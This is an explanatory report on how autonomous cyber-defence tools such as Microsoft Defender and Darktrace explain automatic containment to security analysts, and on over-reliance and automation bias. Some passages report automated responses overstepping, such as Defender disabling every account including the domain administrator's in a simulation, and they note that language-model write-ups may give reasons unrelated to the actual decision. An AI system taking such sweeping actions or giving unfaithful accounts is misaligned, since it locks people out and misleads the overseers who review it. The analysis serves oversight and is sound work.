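# How autonomous cyber-defence systems explain their actions to security analysts, and whether the explanations earn appropriate trust

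## Autonomous response, the analysts who review it, and what appropriate trust means

Autonomous cyber-defence systems are programs that detect a suspected attack on an organisation's computers and act against it without waiting for a person's approval. They may cut a laptop off from the network, disable a user's account or block an internet address. This is called autonomous response, and its main attraction is speed, because an attack can spread before anyone reads the alert. But the software can also do harm. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier definition of the field in which the defending program has to minimise "self-damage" from responses based on noisy sensor data. An example of such damage is isolating a laptop by mistake, which stops an employee from working when there was no attacker.

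A security analyst usually has to find such mistakes by reading what the system shows about its action and judging whether the action was right. What the system shows for this purpose is its explanation, which may be a list of warning signs, a score, a diagram or a paragraph of text. An analyst may like the explanation, trust the system more because of it, or get better at accepting the system's correct actions and overruling its wrong ones. A study can find any of these outcomes without the others.

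### From alert to recovery

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own and others hire one from a service provider. The team works from alerts, which are messages from monitoring tools that something looks suspicious. One platform gathers logs from across the network, other software watches individual computers, and an orchestration tool runs prepared sequences of actions, called playbooks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents and escalate them, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work.

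Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Suppose a detector classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless alerts correctly. Out of a million alerts, 100 belong to attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. An analyst can cope with this, though not well, by closing the other 99. Software that isolated a computer at every flag would cut off roughly 100 healthy machines for each compromised one. A system that acts alone therefore needs far higher precision (the share of its positive decisions that are correct) than one that only raises alerts.

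In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the work that follows once an alert looks serious under Detect, Respond and Recover. Someone first quickly verifies that an incident has occurred and estimates how severe and urgent it is. The team then ranks it against other open incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected machine and the stage the attack has reached, rather than by order of arrival. Containment then keeps the incident from expanding, and eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as malware and breached accounts. During recovery, staff restore the affected systems and check that they work. An after-action report records the incident, the actions taken and the lessons.

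Nelson and colleagues separate recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should think about. They list automatic containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, only as a consideration. They recommend letting incident handlers choose and carry out containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic measures. Their guidance also covers how long containment lasts. An emergency workaround might last hours and a temporary one two weeks, so somebody has to decide how long an isolation stands as well as whether it was justified.

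### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by how much of a decision stays with the person. The best-known scale has ten levels. At the lowest level the human does everything, at higher levels the computer suggests options, and around the middle the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer takes it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting), each of which can be automated to a different degree. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and this change is easy to see in a SOC.

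*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the grades used for self-driving cars to security work. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1 software scores alerts and recommends steps, which analysts approve. At Level 2 the software prepares the response but waits for confirmation before steps such as isolating a critical server. At Level 3 it isolates compromised computers and blocks addresses by itself, while analysts supervise, review periodically and can override it. At Level 4 people only audit and set policy. The scale has no separate level for the veto, which would fall between 2 and 3. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues) proposes a similar scale and points out that many organisations already run Level 3 systems, which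 isolate compromised computers automatically under predefined conditions.

How much autonomy should a given task get? Mohsin and colleagues offer a formula. Autonomy A, between 0 and 1, is

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk, T the analyst's trust in the system, and the λs are weights. Trust is itself a weighted sum of explainability E, past performance P and the absence of uncertainty U:

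T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Under the trust formula, better explanations can earn a system more autonomy even if its performance doesn't improve. Take a fairly complex and risky task (C and R both 0.8, with λs of 0.5), equal weights in the trust formula, and middling performance and uncertainty (P and U both 0.5). With explainability (E) at 0.4, trust comes to 0.47 and autonomy to 0.57, inside the framework's band for Level 2, where the software needs approval before it acts. Raising E alone to 1 lifts trust to 0.67 and autonomy to 0.73, inside the band for Level 3. The system now isolates machines without approval, although it errs as often as before. That could still be sensible if the better explanations let analysts catch more of the errors, but this is an empirical claim that the formula assumes. Mohsin and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that too much trust leads people to overlook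 errors.

In Mohsin and colleagues' own trial, set in a simulated port network, teams of ten defenders worked with an assistant built on a large language model (a program trained to produce text) against four attackers. The assistant began by advising and ended by isolating computers and blocking addresses under supervision, and the average response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes. Analysts sometimes reversed unintended blocks. Mohsin and colleagues report times and alert volumes but not how many wrong blocks the analysts caught or let stand, so the trial does not settle whether the analysts' trust was appropriate.

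### What changes when the system acts first

Under an approval scheme, the analyst decides whether to contain a machine. If the software has already isolated it, the analyst instead decides whether to uphold the containment, extend it to other machines and accounts, or reverse it.

Autonomous response also changes what happens when an analyst does nothing. Ignoring a request for approval leaves a possibly compromised machine connected, which helps the attacker, whereas ignoring a completed containment leaves a possibly healthy machine cut off, perhaps for days.

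Containment also affects the evidence. A compromised laptop that stays online may contact the attacker's server or probe other machines on the network, which would confirm the suspicion. Once isolated, the laptop goes quiet whether or not an attacker was there. Nelson and colleagues describe a related trade-off between returning to normal operation quickly and watching the attacker for longer. Autonomous response settles that trade-off before the analyst reviews the case, so the analyst depends more heavily on what the system recorded before it acted.

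An explanation written for an alert mostly covers why something looked suspicious, which is only part of what an analyst needs to decide whether to uphold or reverse a containment. To extend a containment, the analyst needs to know what else the attacker touched. To reverse one safely, it helps to know exactly what the software changed and what undoing it would affect. Yaich and colleagues propose that SOCs treat the oversight of software agents as a separate function. Tier 1 would review and approve proposed containments, tier 2 would adjust the response strategy, and tier 3 would shape the agents themselves. However, tier 1 would still be reviewing proposals, which is a different job from reviewing actions the software has already taken.

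### Kinds of explanation

A system that has isolated an accountant's laptop at two in the morning could explain the action in several ways, and many products combine them.

| Kind | What it is | What the analyst might see |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator-based explanation | A list of the observable signs of attack on which the decision rests | A known malicious file, and a command that deletes backups |
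| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input contributed to the model's output | "Number of files renamed" contributed most, "hour of day" a little |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of what would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise | With fewer than 50 renamed files the laptop would have stayed online |
| Written reasons | Sentences, from a template or a language model, that say why the system acted | A short paragraph on suspected ransomware |
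| Confidence score | A number for how sure the system is | 96% |
| Graph or timeline | A picture of how events, machines and accounts connect, or of their order | An email, then a download, then mass renaming |

SHAP and LIME are the common methods of feature attribution. An explanation in any format can be clear and persuasive and still misreport the cause of a decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. For example, a language model that writes up a containment afterwards may give excellent reasons for isolating the laptop, even though those reasons played no part in the software's decision.

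A confidence score of 96% is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 96% of the cases with that score prove to be real attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, note that raw scores from detection models are often miscalibrated, so they correct the scores before an analyst would see them. They treat SHAP and LIME only as added context, reasoning that people can put too much trust in an unreliable model that looks interpretable.

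### Trust, reliance and two rates of error

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as whether the analyst upholds the containment. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with the help of AI, and they stress that neither implies the other. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them. Someone else may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as an analyst on a night shift might.

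*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that compared participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A high rating on a trust scale is therefore weak evidence that a person will follow a system's advice, and no evidence that they will follow it in the right cases.

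Appropriate trust is trust that matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. Its behavioural counterpart, in the definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, is the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on the difference. There are two ways to fail. Over-reliance is accepting the system's decision when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Each is best stated as a rate with its own denominator:

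- over-reliance rate = wrong containments that the analyst upholds ÷ all wrong containments
- under-reliance rate = right containments that the analyst reverses ÷ all right containments

An invented example shows why overall accuracy cannot replace them. A system carries out 1,000 containments, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong, matching the 99% precision Microsoft reports for its own product. Two analysts, Ruth and Omar, each review all 1,000. Ruth upholds every one, while Omar reverses 8 of the wrong ones but also 20 of the right ones.

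| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) |
| Over-reliance | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Under-reliance | 0 of 990 (0%) | 20 of 990 (2.0%) |

Ruth has the better score but has contributed nothing, since she could have reached 99% without reading a single explanation. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well but is merely complying. Omar can, to some extent, tell wrong containments from correct ones. Of the 28 containments he reversed, 8 had been wrong (29%), compared with 1% in the whole set.

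Whether the organisation should prefer Omar depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let W be the harm from leaving a wrong containment in place and M the harm from releasing a machine that an attacker controls. Ruth's errors do 10W of harm and Omar's do 2W + 20M, so Omar does better only if W is more than two and a half times M. That seems unlikely for an accountant's laptop, but it may well be true for a server that handles a hospital's drug orders.

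Chowdhury and Tanvir work with the opposite imbalance. In their model of alert sorting a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and an analyst should escalate an alert whenever the calibrated probability of an attack is at least

t = (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

which here is 1/11, or about 9%. Carried over to containment, the same reasoning tells the analyst to uphold unless the chance of a real attack is below 9%. Omar's reversals were real attacks 71% of the time. At that cost ratio his errors come to 202W against Ruth's 10W, and he would do better to keep doubtful machines isolated while he investigates. The ratio of ten to one is an assumption, and Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule by simulation on a public set of network records, without any analysts.

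Over-reliance on a very precise system is hard to measure because the system is rarely wrong. With only 10 wrong cases, Omar's rate of 2 in 10 has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. A SOC could watch its analysts for months and still not know whether they catch the system's mistakes. Experimenters get round this by planting more errors than a good product would make, but frequent errors may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

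Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used a multi-step procedure. Usually, a participant answers alone, sees the advice, then answers again, which shows what the advice changed. An analyst who sees a containment only after the system has completed it has no first answer to compare with.

An overall improvement in appropriate reliance can also hide a lack of improvement in one of the two rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another experiment with AI advice, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the advice was correct. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped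 people tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies ideas from research on people to language models that check code, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems that the aid did not flag. Upholding a wrong containment is an error of commission. An analyst makes an error of omission by confirming that the isolated laptop was compromised but never looking at the second machine the attacker had reached. Errors of omission are the ones that matter when deciding whether to extend a containment, but the over-reliance rate does not count them because its denominator includes only containments that the system made.

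Trained analysts are probably less likely than novices to accept a wrong decision from an automated system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices, so their results probably overstate how readily a professional accepts a wrong decision.

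However, SOC analysts who face long streams of mostly false alerts start to skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign, according to Ndichu and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had more favourable attitudes to AI.

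The effort of checking may be the factor that an explanation can change most. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that names a malicious file and links to the log entry gives the analyst examining the accountant's laptop something to check straight away. If the system gives only a confidence score of 96%, the analyst has to repeat the investigation or accept the score unchecked.

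## Microsoft Defender: explaining a containment that has already happened

Microsoft Defender XDR is a commercial security suite that monitors an organisation's computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. Its autonomous-response feature, automatic attack disruption, contains a device or account that an attacker appears to control and leaves the analyst to review the action afterwards. Microsoft launched the feature in November 2022. In October 2023 it extended the feature to customers who run only Defender for Endpoint, the part of the suite that protects individual computers, and switched it on by default. A preview released in May 2026 added full isolation of workstations, as in the earlier example of the accountant's laptop.

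### How Defender decides to contain

Microsoft says Defender responds to an attack in three stages. It first groups the alerts that seem to belong to the same attack into a single incident. It then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread. Finally, if confidence in the verdict is high enough, it contains them. Grouping the alerts helps Defender reach that confidence. A burst of remote logins could come from an administrator at work, but it is much less likely to be innocent if it follows a phishing email and a sign-in from an unfamiliar country.

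Several kinds of model contribute to the verdict, including graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models. When a rule blocks a file because its hash is on a list, the rule is the whole explanation. A verdict that many models reach together cannot be explained that briefly, so Defender can only show the analyst a selection or summary of the reasons.

Containment also takes several forms, and an analyst who wants to reverse one needs to know which was used. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, an independent blog post, distinguishes two device actions. When Defender "contains" a device, in Microsoft's narrower use of the word, the organisation's other protected computers block communication with it, so the action works even on a machine without Defender software. When Defender isolates a device, the Defender software on that machine blocks nearly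 all traffic except its connection to Defender. For accounts, disabling a user suspends the account in the organisation's identity system, while containing a user blocks the account only on computers that Defender protects.

### What the analyst sees

The first sign of a containment is usually a tag in the incident queue. According to Microsoft, the tag reads "Attack Disruption" and appears with the type of threat, such as ransomware. When the analyst opens the incident, a yellow banner highlights the automatic action and links to the relevant entries in the Action center, a log of responses across the organisation. Below the banner, the incident graph shows how the devices, accounts and other parts of the incident connect, and labels the assets Defender has acted on, for example "account disabled".

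To the right, a summary card lists the automatic actions since the first alert and links to the affected assets. It also links to the Activities tab, which gives the start time of each action and the alert that triggered it. A preview column in the tab shows whether each containment is still in force. The Action center does not show this, but the analyst can undo an action there.

| Element | What was done | Why | How to reverse it |
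|---|---|---|---|
| Incident tag | Only that Defender acted | Type of threat | No |
| Banner | Yes | No | Link to the Action center |
| Incident graph | Current status of each asset | Partly, through the connections in the attack | Release command on the selected asset |
| Summary card | Yes, with the assets affected | No | No |
| Activities tab | Yes, with times and current status | The triggering alert | No, but it shows whether there is still anything to reverse |
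| Action center | Yes, as a log of past actions | Little beyond the details of the action | Yes |

The interface therefore shows what Defender did much better than why. An analyst can open the triggering alert and check the behaviour behind it, and easy checks like this tend to reduce over-reliance. But the alert is only part of the reason for a verdict that Microsoft says rests on the whole incident. Microsoft documents neither a confidence score for the individual case in these views nor an explanation of why Defender chose one action over another.

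The same portal does show reasons for actions that still need approval. When Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant, recommends a response, its card lists the action, the target and the rationale, according to Microsoft. Analysts therefore get a more explicit explanation for an action they can still refuse than for a containment that has already happened.

Analysts can also search the underlying records, though these are easy to misread. The device events table logs each attempt that a containment blocked, but not the containment itself. If Defender contains one account and the attacker tries to use it 300 times, the table may show 300 events. A separate table lists the containment actions for the whole organisation.

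### The QNET incident

To introduce device isolation, Microsoft published an account of a 2026 incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse to run scripts from the web. The program contacted an address the attacker controlled and downloaded a second piece of malicious code. Microsoft's timeline continues as follows.

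| Time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise an alarm within the same second | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation playbook starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 128 |

Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds following the first detection correlating the alerts and choosing a response, and 26 carrying it out. Microsoft says the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker's code had about 3 to 55 minutes on the machine before isolation.

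Some of the published account would help an analyst check the decision. One engine flagged suspicious commands linked to RunMRU, the Windows registry key that stores commands typed into the Run box. An analyst could read those commands, find out which program started mshta.exe, and ask whether anyone at QNET had a legitimate reason to contact the address.

Microsoft also maps the incident to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Six of the mapping's ten rows describe behaviour on the machine that an analyst can compare with the logs, such as the misuse of mshta.exe and its web traffic to the attacker. Another row records Defender's own response, and the last three list things that isolation prevented, including spread to other machines. Those three rows are not evidence that the isolation was right, because an isolated laptop would show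 none of this activity whether or not it had been compromised.

The most useful part is the reason for choosing isolation. Microsoft explains that malicious code was already running under the user's account, that only one device was involved, and that there were no signs of spread. An analyst could check each of these conditions, and together they link the evidence to the action. The explanation also hints at a counterfactual, since Microsoft writes that containing the user is often enough when an attack works mainly through a stolen identity. It is unclear whether Defender recorded this reason at 09:25:02 or a writer at Microsoft reconstructed it later. If it was reconstructed, it may be sensible but differ from the reason Defender actually acted on.

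The account omits the file's hash, the malicious address, the exact commands and any confidence score. Microsoft may have left some of these out to protect its customer, and live alerts often include known malicious addresses and file hashes.

The account is also inconsistent about how far the attack got. In the timeline, the second piece of code runs at 09:23:20, but elsewhere Microsoft says the isolation stopped the attack before that code had fully run. The account gives two start times for mshta.exe as well, about 09:23:20 in the ATT&CK mapping and before 09:22 in the timeline. An analyst would need to settle these points before deciding whether to reconnect the laptop or wipe it.

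Nobody at QNET had this write-up during the incident. According to Microsoft, the analyst who picked up the case received a machine that Defender had already isolated and a complete timeline of actions. The ATT&CK mapping and the stated reason for isolating the machine appear in the later write-up, and the documented views described above have no obvious place to show that reason.

Microsoft's post also quotes Ben Bredenkamp, the group chief information officer at QI Group, who praises the clear alerts and says the early isolation gave his organisation confidence. Microsoft chose this testimonial from an executive, and the isolation he describes seems to have been correct. His praise is some evidence that a customer likes and trusts the product, but it can't show whether QNET's analysts would notice a wrong isolation.

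### What the 99% figure covers

An analyst who has little explanation for a particular containment must rely more on the system's track record. Microsoft states that Defender maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions, based on real production data. Confidence here means the precision of its detectors, measured by signal-to-noise ratio, so 99% is 99 correct detections for every false one. In an older version of the article, Microsoft claimed a high ratio but gave no number.

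Microsoft measured the figure itself. It classifies each detection as true or false by combining the outputs of machine-learning models, correlation across its products, and the judgement of its experts. It also tests new detectors in audit mode, without letting them act, before releasing them gradually. Production data is a better basis for such a claim than a laboratory test, but Microsoft uses some of the same kinds of evidence to reach its verdicts and to check them. If the correlation software mistakes a backup program for ransomware, Microsoft may repeat the error when it classifies the detection, unless an expert or the customer spots it.

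Microsoft asks customers to report false positives from its automated investigations, but in describing the 99% figure it doesn't say whether these reports, or a customer's decision to undo a containment, count as errors. The description also omits the number of detections and the period they cover.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is an average, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular containment is right. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 containments concern familiar ransomware and are right 99.9% of the time, while the other 100 concern unusual administrative activity and are right 91% of the time. Overall precision is still 99%, but 9% of the containments in the second group are wrong. A calibrated score for each case would show analysts this difference.

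Precision also leaves out missed attacks, so a vendor can raise it by acting less often. If Defender faced 1,000 real attacks, a strict threshold for action might lead it to contain 99 of them and one healthy machine, for a precision of 99%, while missing 901 attacks. With a looser threshold, it might contain 900 attacks and 50 healthy machines, which would lower precision to about 95%, but it would miss only 100 attacks. Microsoft claimed in 2023 that attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from attempts to encrypt them, but that figure comes from internal data and covers only one kind of harm.

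The harm a mistake would do is missing as well, though it would be far greater for a domain controller, the server that checks people's logins, than for the accountant's laptop. Microsoft limits this risk by restricting automatic isolation to workstations and blocking only selected traffic on critical servers. Customers can also exempt particular machines and accounts, although Microsoft discourages this because an exempt machine loses the protection. As trackr.live notes, the 99% figure doesn't show how often mistakes happen in any one organisation, and Microsoft has published no aggregate false-positive rate.

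### What outsiders have found

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested Defender in a laboratory network of eight computers. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack software they used. Over nine days they ran 20 attacks while two language-model agents adjusted Defender's ordinary protection rules. Defender's autonomous layer stayed at its default setting of full automation. They report "no per-decision visibility" into the classifier behind user containment. Customers have only coarse controls, mainly the level of automation and a list of exempt accounts.

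The most important finding for an analyst is that containment was incomplete. In the attacks where containment occurred after the first rule changes, Defender contained essentially one account, the one from which NodeZero began to spread. It did not contain the other accounts that NodeZero used, including administrator accounts. The "contained" label on the graph therefore does not mean that containment is complete, and an analyst who checked only the contained account would make an error of omission.

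Prinos and Brush also report that Defender's autonomous behaviour changed without any change to its settings. Events involving contained users rose from 111 in a baseline attack on 18 May to 991 in another on 20 May. These events are blocked attempts, and NodeZero doesn't follow the same path every time, so the rise could partly reflect a more active attacker rather than a change in Defender. Alerts left over from earlier runs also made Defender quicker to intervene, and the counts were much lower in later baseline runs, after Prinos and Brush began clearing those alerts between runs. An analyst may still see Defender respond differently to two similar attacks, with no explanation of which earlier activity made the difference.

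An incident at a real organisation shows that unexplained containment can mislead analysts even when the detection is right. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports the incident from *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute student paper. In spring 2025, a user typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender was responsible. They took the restrictions for signs of an attacker moving through the network and escalated the case to the security leadership as an emergency.

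In this case, the analysts just didn't know who had acted. The tag and the banner show this to anyone who opens the incident page, but an analyst may first hear of the problem from a user who can't log in. CSO Online doesn't report whether these analysts had seen either. The detection would probably count as a success by Microsoft's measure, since the phishing was real.

Enriquez also simulated an attacker working through many accounts in a test network with 18 users. Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain. CSO Online describes this as a way for attackers to turn the defence against its owner. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but it advises keeping attack disruption on and exempting selected accounts and devices where necessary.

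None of this tests the 99% figure. Prinos and Brush's laboratory had no ordinary employees for Defender to contain by mistake, and Enriquez's simulation was designed to trigger containment. Neither study measured how often analysts uphold a wrong containment.

### Undo and automatic release

Microsoft allows for errors by letting the security team undo every automatic action. Undo doesn't help an analyst judge whether a containment was right, but it makes a mistaken judgement easier to correct. In the earlier comparison between Ruth and Omar, it would reduce the harm from each wrong containment, provided that someone recognises it as wrong. The explanation and the undo command therefore depend on each other. Without a good explanation, an analyst who can reverse an isolation in two clicks still has to guess whether to do so, and Microsoft warns that releasing an asset too early could let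 the attacker resume.

Attempts to undo a containment can also fail in practice. Enriquez's simulation shows that administrators may be unable to reverse anything if Defender has disabled their own accounts. Microsoft also warns, according to trackr.live, that an isolated laptop which sends all its traffic through a company VPN can lose its connection to Defender. Microsoft offers a script that forces the release of isolated machines that stop responding. Each script works on a single device and is valid for three days, according to IT-Administrator's *Preview*. Prinos and Brush found that they could release isolated devices through software but had to release contained users by hand.

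The computer's user may also need an explanation. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Windows shows a notification when Defender isolates the computer, but macOS and Linux do not. Users who see no notification will probably report a broken network connection, and the help desk may try to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

Automatic isolation also ends by itself after a set time, so a healthy machine won't stay offline indefinitely if nobody reviews the case. But a compromised machine will also eventually go back online if the analyst does nothing, so the analyst needs to know when the isolation will end. The Activities tab shows whether a containment is active, but Microsoft's description of the tab doesn't mention an expiry time.

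Records of releases do not show how often Defender was wrong. *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, reports that security teams usually re-enable a disabled account after analysing the incident. They do this even when the containment was correct, once they have changed the password and removed the attacker. In one example, 44% of the accounts were still disabled two weeks later. eyalh takes this as a sign that nobody needed them, but some may have belonged to people whose cases no analyst had reviewed. Defender would have to record the analyst's verdict on the original decision separately from the release to distinguish these possibilities.

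## Darktrace: explaining action taken against unusual behaviour

Darktrace, a security company founded in 2013, sells software that learns how an organisation's devices and users normally behave and can act by itself when one of them behaves unusually. At QNET, Microsoft could point to a misused Windows program and an address the attacker controlled. Darktrace's software may act on a connection because the device has never made one like it before, even if the connection matches no list of known threats. The analyst who reviews the action then has to decide whether the behaviour came from an attacker or from a change in somebody's work.

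Darktrace (2026) calls the learned baseline a "Unique Behavioral Profile" and says the software updates it continuously. Older Darktrace documents call the baseline the "pattern of life" and the autonomous response Antigena or RESPOND. Another component, Cyber AI Analyst, investigates alerts. Iddya (2026) writes in *How the ActiveAI Security Portal Helps MSSPs and SOC Teams* that this component groups related activity into incidents and does the sorting and investigation that tier 1 and tier 2 analysts would otherwise do.

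### What the software can do to a device

Darktrace lists the available responses on its product page. They range from blocking one kind of connection to cutting the device off.

| Response | Effect | What an analyst needs to know to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The software picks an option from the details of the alert, such as blocking only the port used for file sharing | Which option it picked |
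| Block matching connections | Stops the suspicious connection and any later ones like it | Whether anyone needs that kind of connection |
| Enforce pattern of life | Allows only what is normal for the device, or for a group of similar devices | What the software counts as normal |
| Block traffic or quarantine | Stops incoming traffic, outgoing traffic or both | What the organisation uses the device for |
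| Act through another product | A firewall blocks addresses, or a tool such as Microsoft Defender isolates the device | Which product has to release the device |

Enforcing the pattern of life is the most distinctive of these actions. Suppose the accountant starts sending files to a new payroll service and the software mistakes this for data theft. Full isolation would stop all work on the laptop, whereas enforcing the pattern of life would stop only the new task, so the mistake would do less harm. But an attacker who uses only the mail and file servers that the accountant uses every day can continue, so an analyst who upholds the action still has to consider what an attacker could do within the baseline.

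### Why an anomaly is harder to explain than a match

If the software blocks an address because it appears on a list of malicious servers, the analyst can look it up and see who listed it and why. The entry means much the same in any organisation. To assess a connection that is merely unusual for one laptop, the analyst needs to see the baseline (what the laptop normally does, and over what period), the departure from it, and some reason to think an attacker caused the departure.

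That last reason is the hardest to supply, because most unusual behaviour is harmless. In a hypothetical organisation, 20 laptops a day contact a server that nobody there has used before, all for legitimate reasons. Once in 50 days, malware also causes such a contact. The laptop downloads a script from the new server in half of the attacks and 0.5% of the legitimate contacts. It contacts the server again at regular intervals in half of the attacks and 2% of the legitimate contacts. If these signs occur independently, the expected numbers over 50 days are as follows.

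| Signs on the laptop | Legitimate cases | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New server | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| New server and script | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| New server, script and regular contact | 0.1 | 0.25 | 71% |

An explanation consisting only of "this device has never contacted this server" describes the first row, however rare the connection looks. The evidence for an attack comes from the combination of signs, which is roughly how Darktrace describes its own detections. Kellie Regan, a product marketing director at Darktrace, discusses three investigations linked to ARTEX, an open-source framework that attackers use to run teams of AI agents. She writes that many of the steps looked like everyday administration and only the sequence made sense as an attack. Darktrace's *From Click to Command* describes intrusions on Mac computers in which containment likewise came after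 several anomalies had converged. Waiting for more signs improves the explanation the analyst receives but leaves the attacker more time to act.

The independence assumption can fail badly. A new backup program might contact an unfamiliar server, download a script and check in every hour, producing several anomalies with one harmless cause. An analyst therefore has to look for a single cause that could explain them all, and a list of anomalies is of little help if it leaves out recent software changes.

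### From the event log to the written summary

Darktrace (2016) describes an early version of the interface, the Threat Visualizer, which puts abnormalities in a "threat tray". Analysts investigate them using a log of the device's events, graphs, a search function and captures of the raw network traffic. Darktrace's *A Security Analyst's View* follows an analyst through one alert, about a task that one computer had scheduled on another. The analyst first opens the detection model to see what triggered the alert. The model matches any message containing two particular strings, and one match within an hour is enough to trigger an alert.

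This detection was really a fixed rule, and the rule's logic is a complete and faithful explanation of the alert. But the logic doesn't show whether the activity was normal, so the analyst still has to check the event log to see whether the two computers often interact in this way.

Graphs suit that question better than a log because they can show a device's history next to its current behaviour. Even a simple display can help. *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) describes an attack in which the interface showed that an outside address had first appeared on the customer's network on 19 December 2025. An analyst can quickly check when an address first appeared, but the date doesn't explain why it appeared.

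According to Regan, the current portal lists each alert with its severity, the affected devices and the number of events. Selecting an alert opens a panel with the sequence of events behind the incident. Microsoft's incident page has a similar layout, with a graph and a log of actions. Darktrace has also added a tab for forensic evidence, which it says investigators can collect from a computer contained by CrowdStrike's software while the containment stays in place. This partly makes up for the evidence that containment cuts off.

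Darktrace's Cyber AI Analyst writes the explanations. CIO World Asia's *Darktrace Uplifts Security Teams with Updates to Its Cyber AI Platform* (2022) reported the company's promise of "explainable AI" that communicates decisions and actions in plain English. According to Darktrace (2021), an incident report generally includes a narrative summary, a detailed timeline and a list of related alerts and devices.

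Elastic, whose software collects logs from other security products, publishes a sample record with one of these summaries. A device had made unusual connections to a wide range of machines over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. According to the summary, this could be legitimate administration or a compromised machine trying to spread, and is worth investigating further if nobody expected it.

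Naming an innocent explanation is good practice because it gives the analyst something to rule out. But the summary doesn't say how many machines the device usually connects to, so the analyst can't tell how far this activity departs from normal. A related alert in Elastic's record is useful because it shows that the device had recently become active again after a period of disuse. An attacker might be using an old machine, or a technician might be setting up a spare laptop. The record also rates the incident "critical", with a score of about 73, but the summary doesn't explain why.

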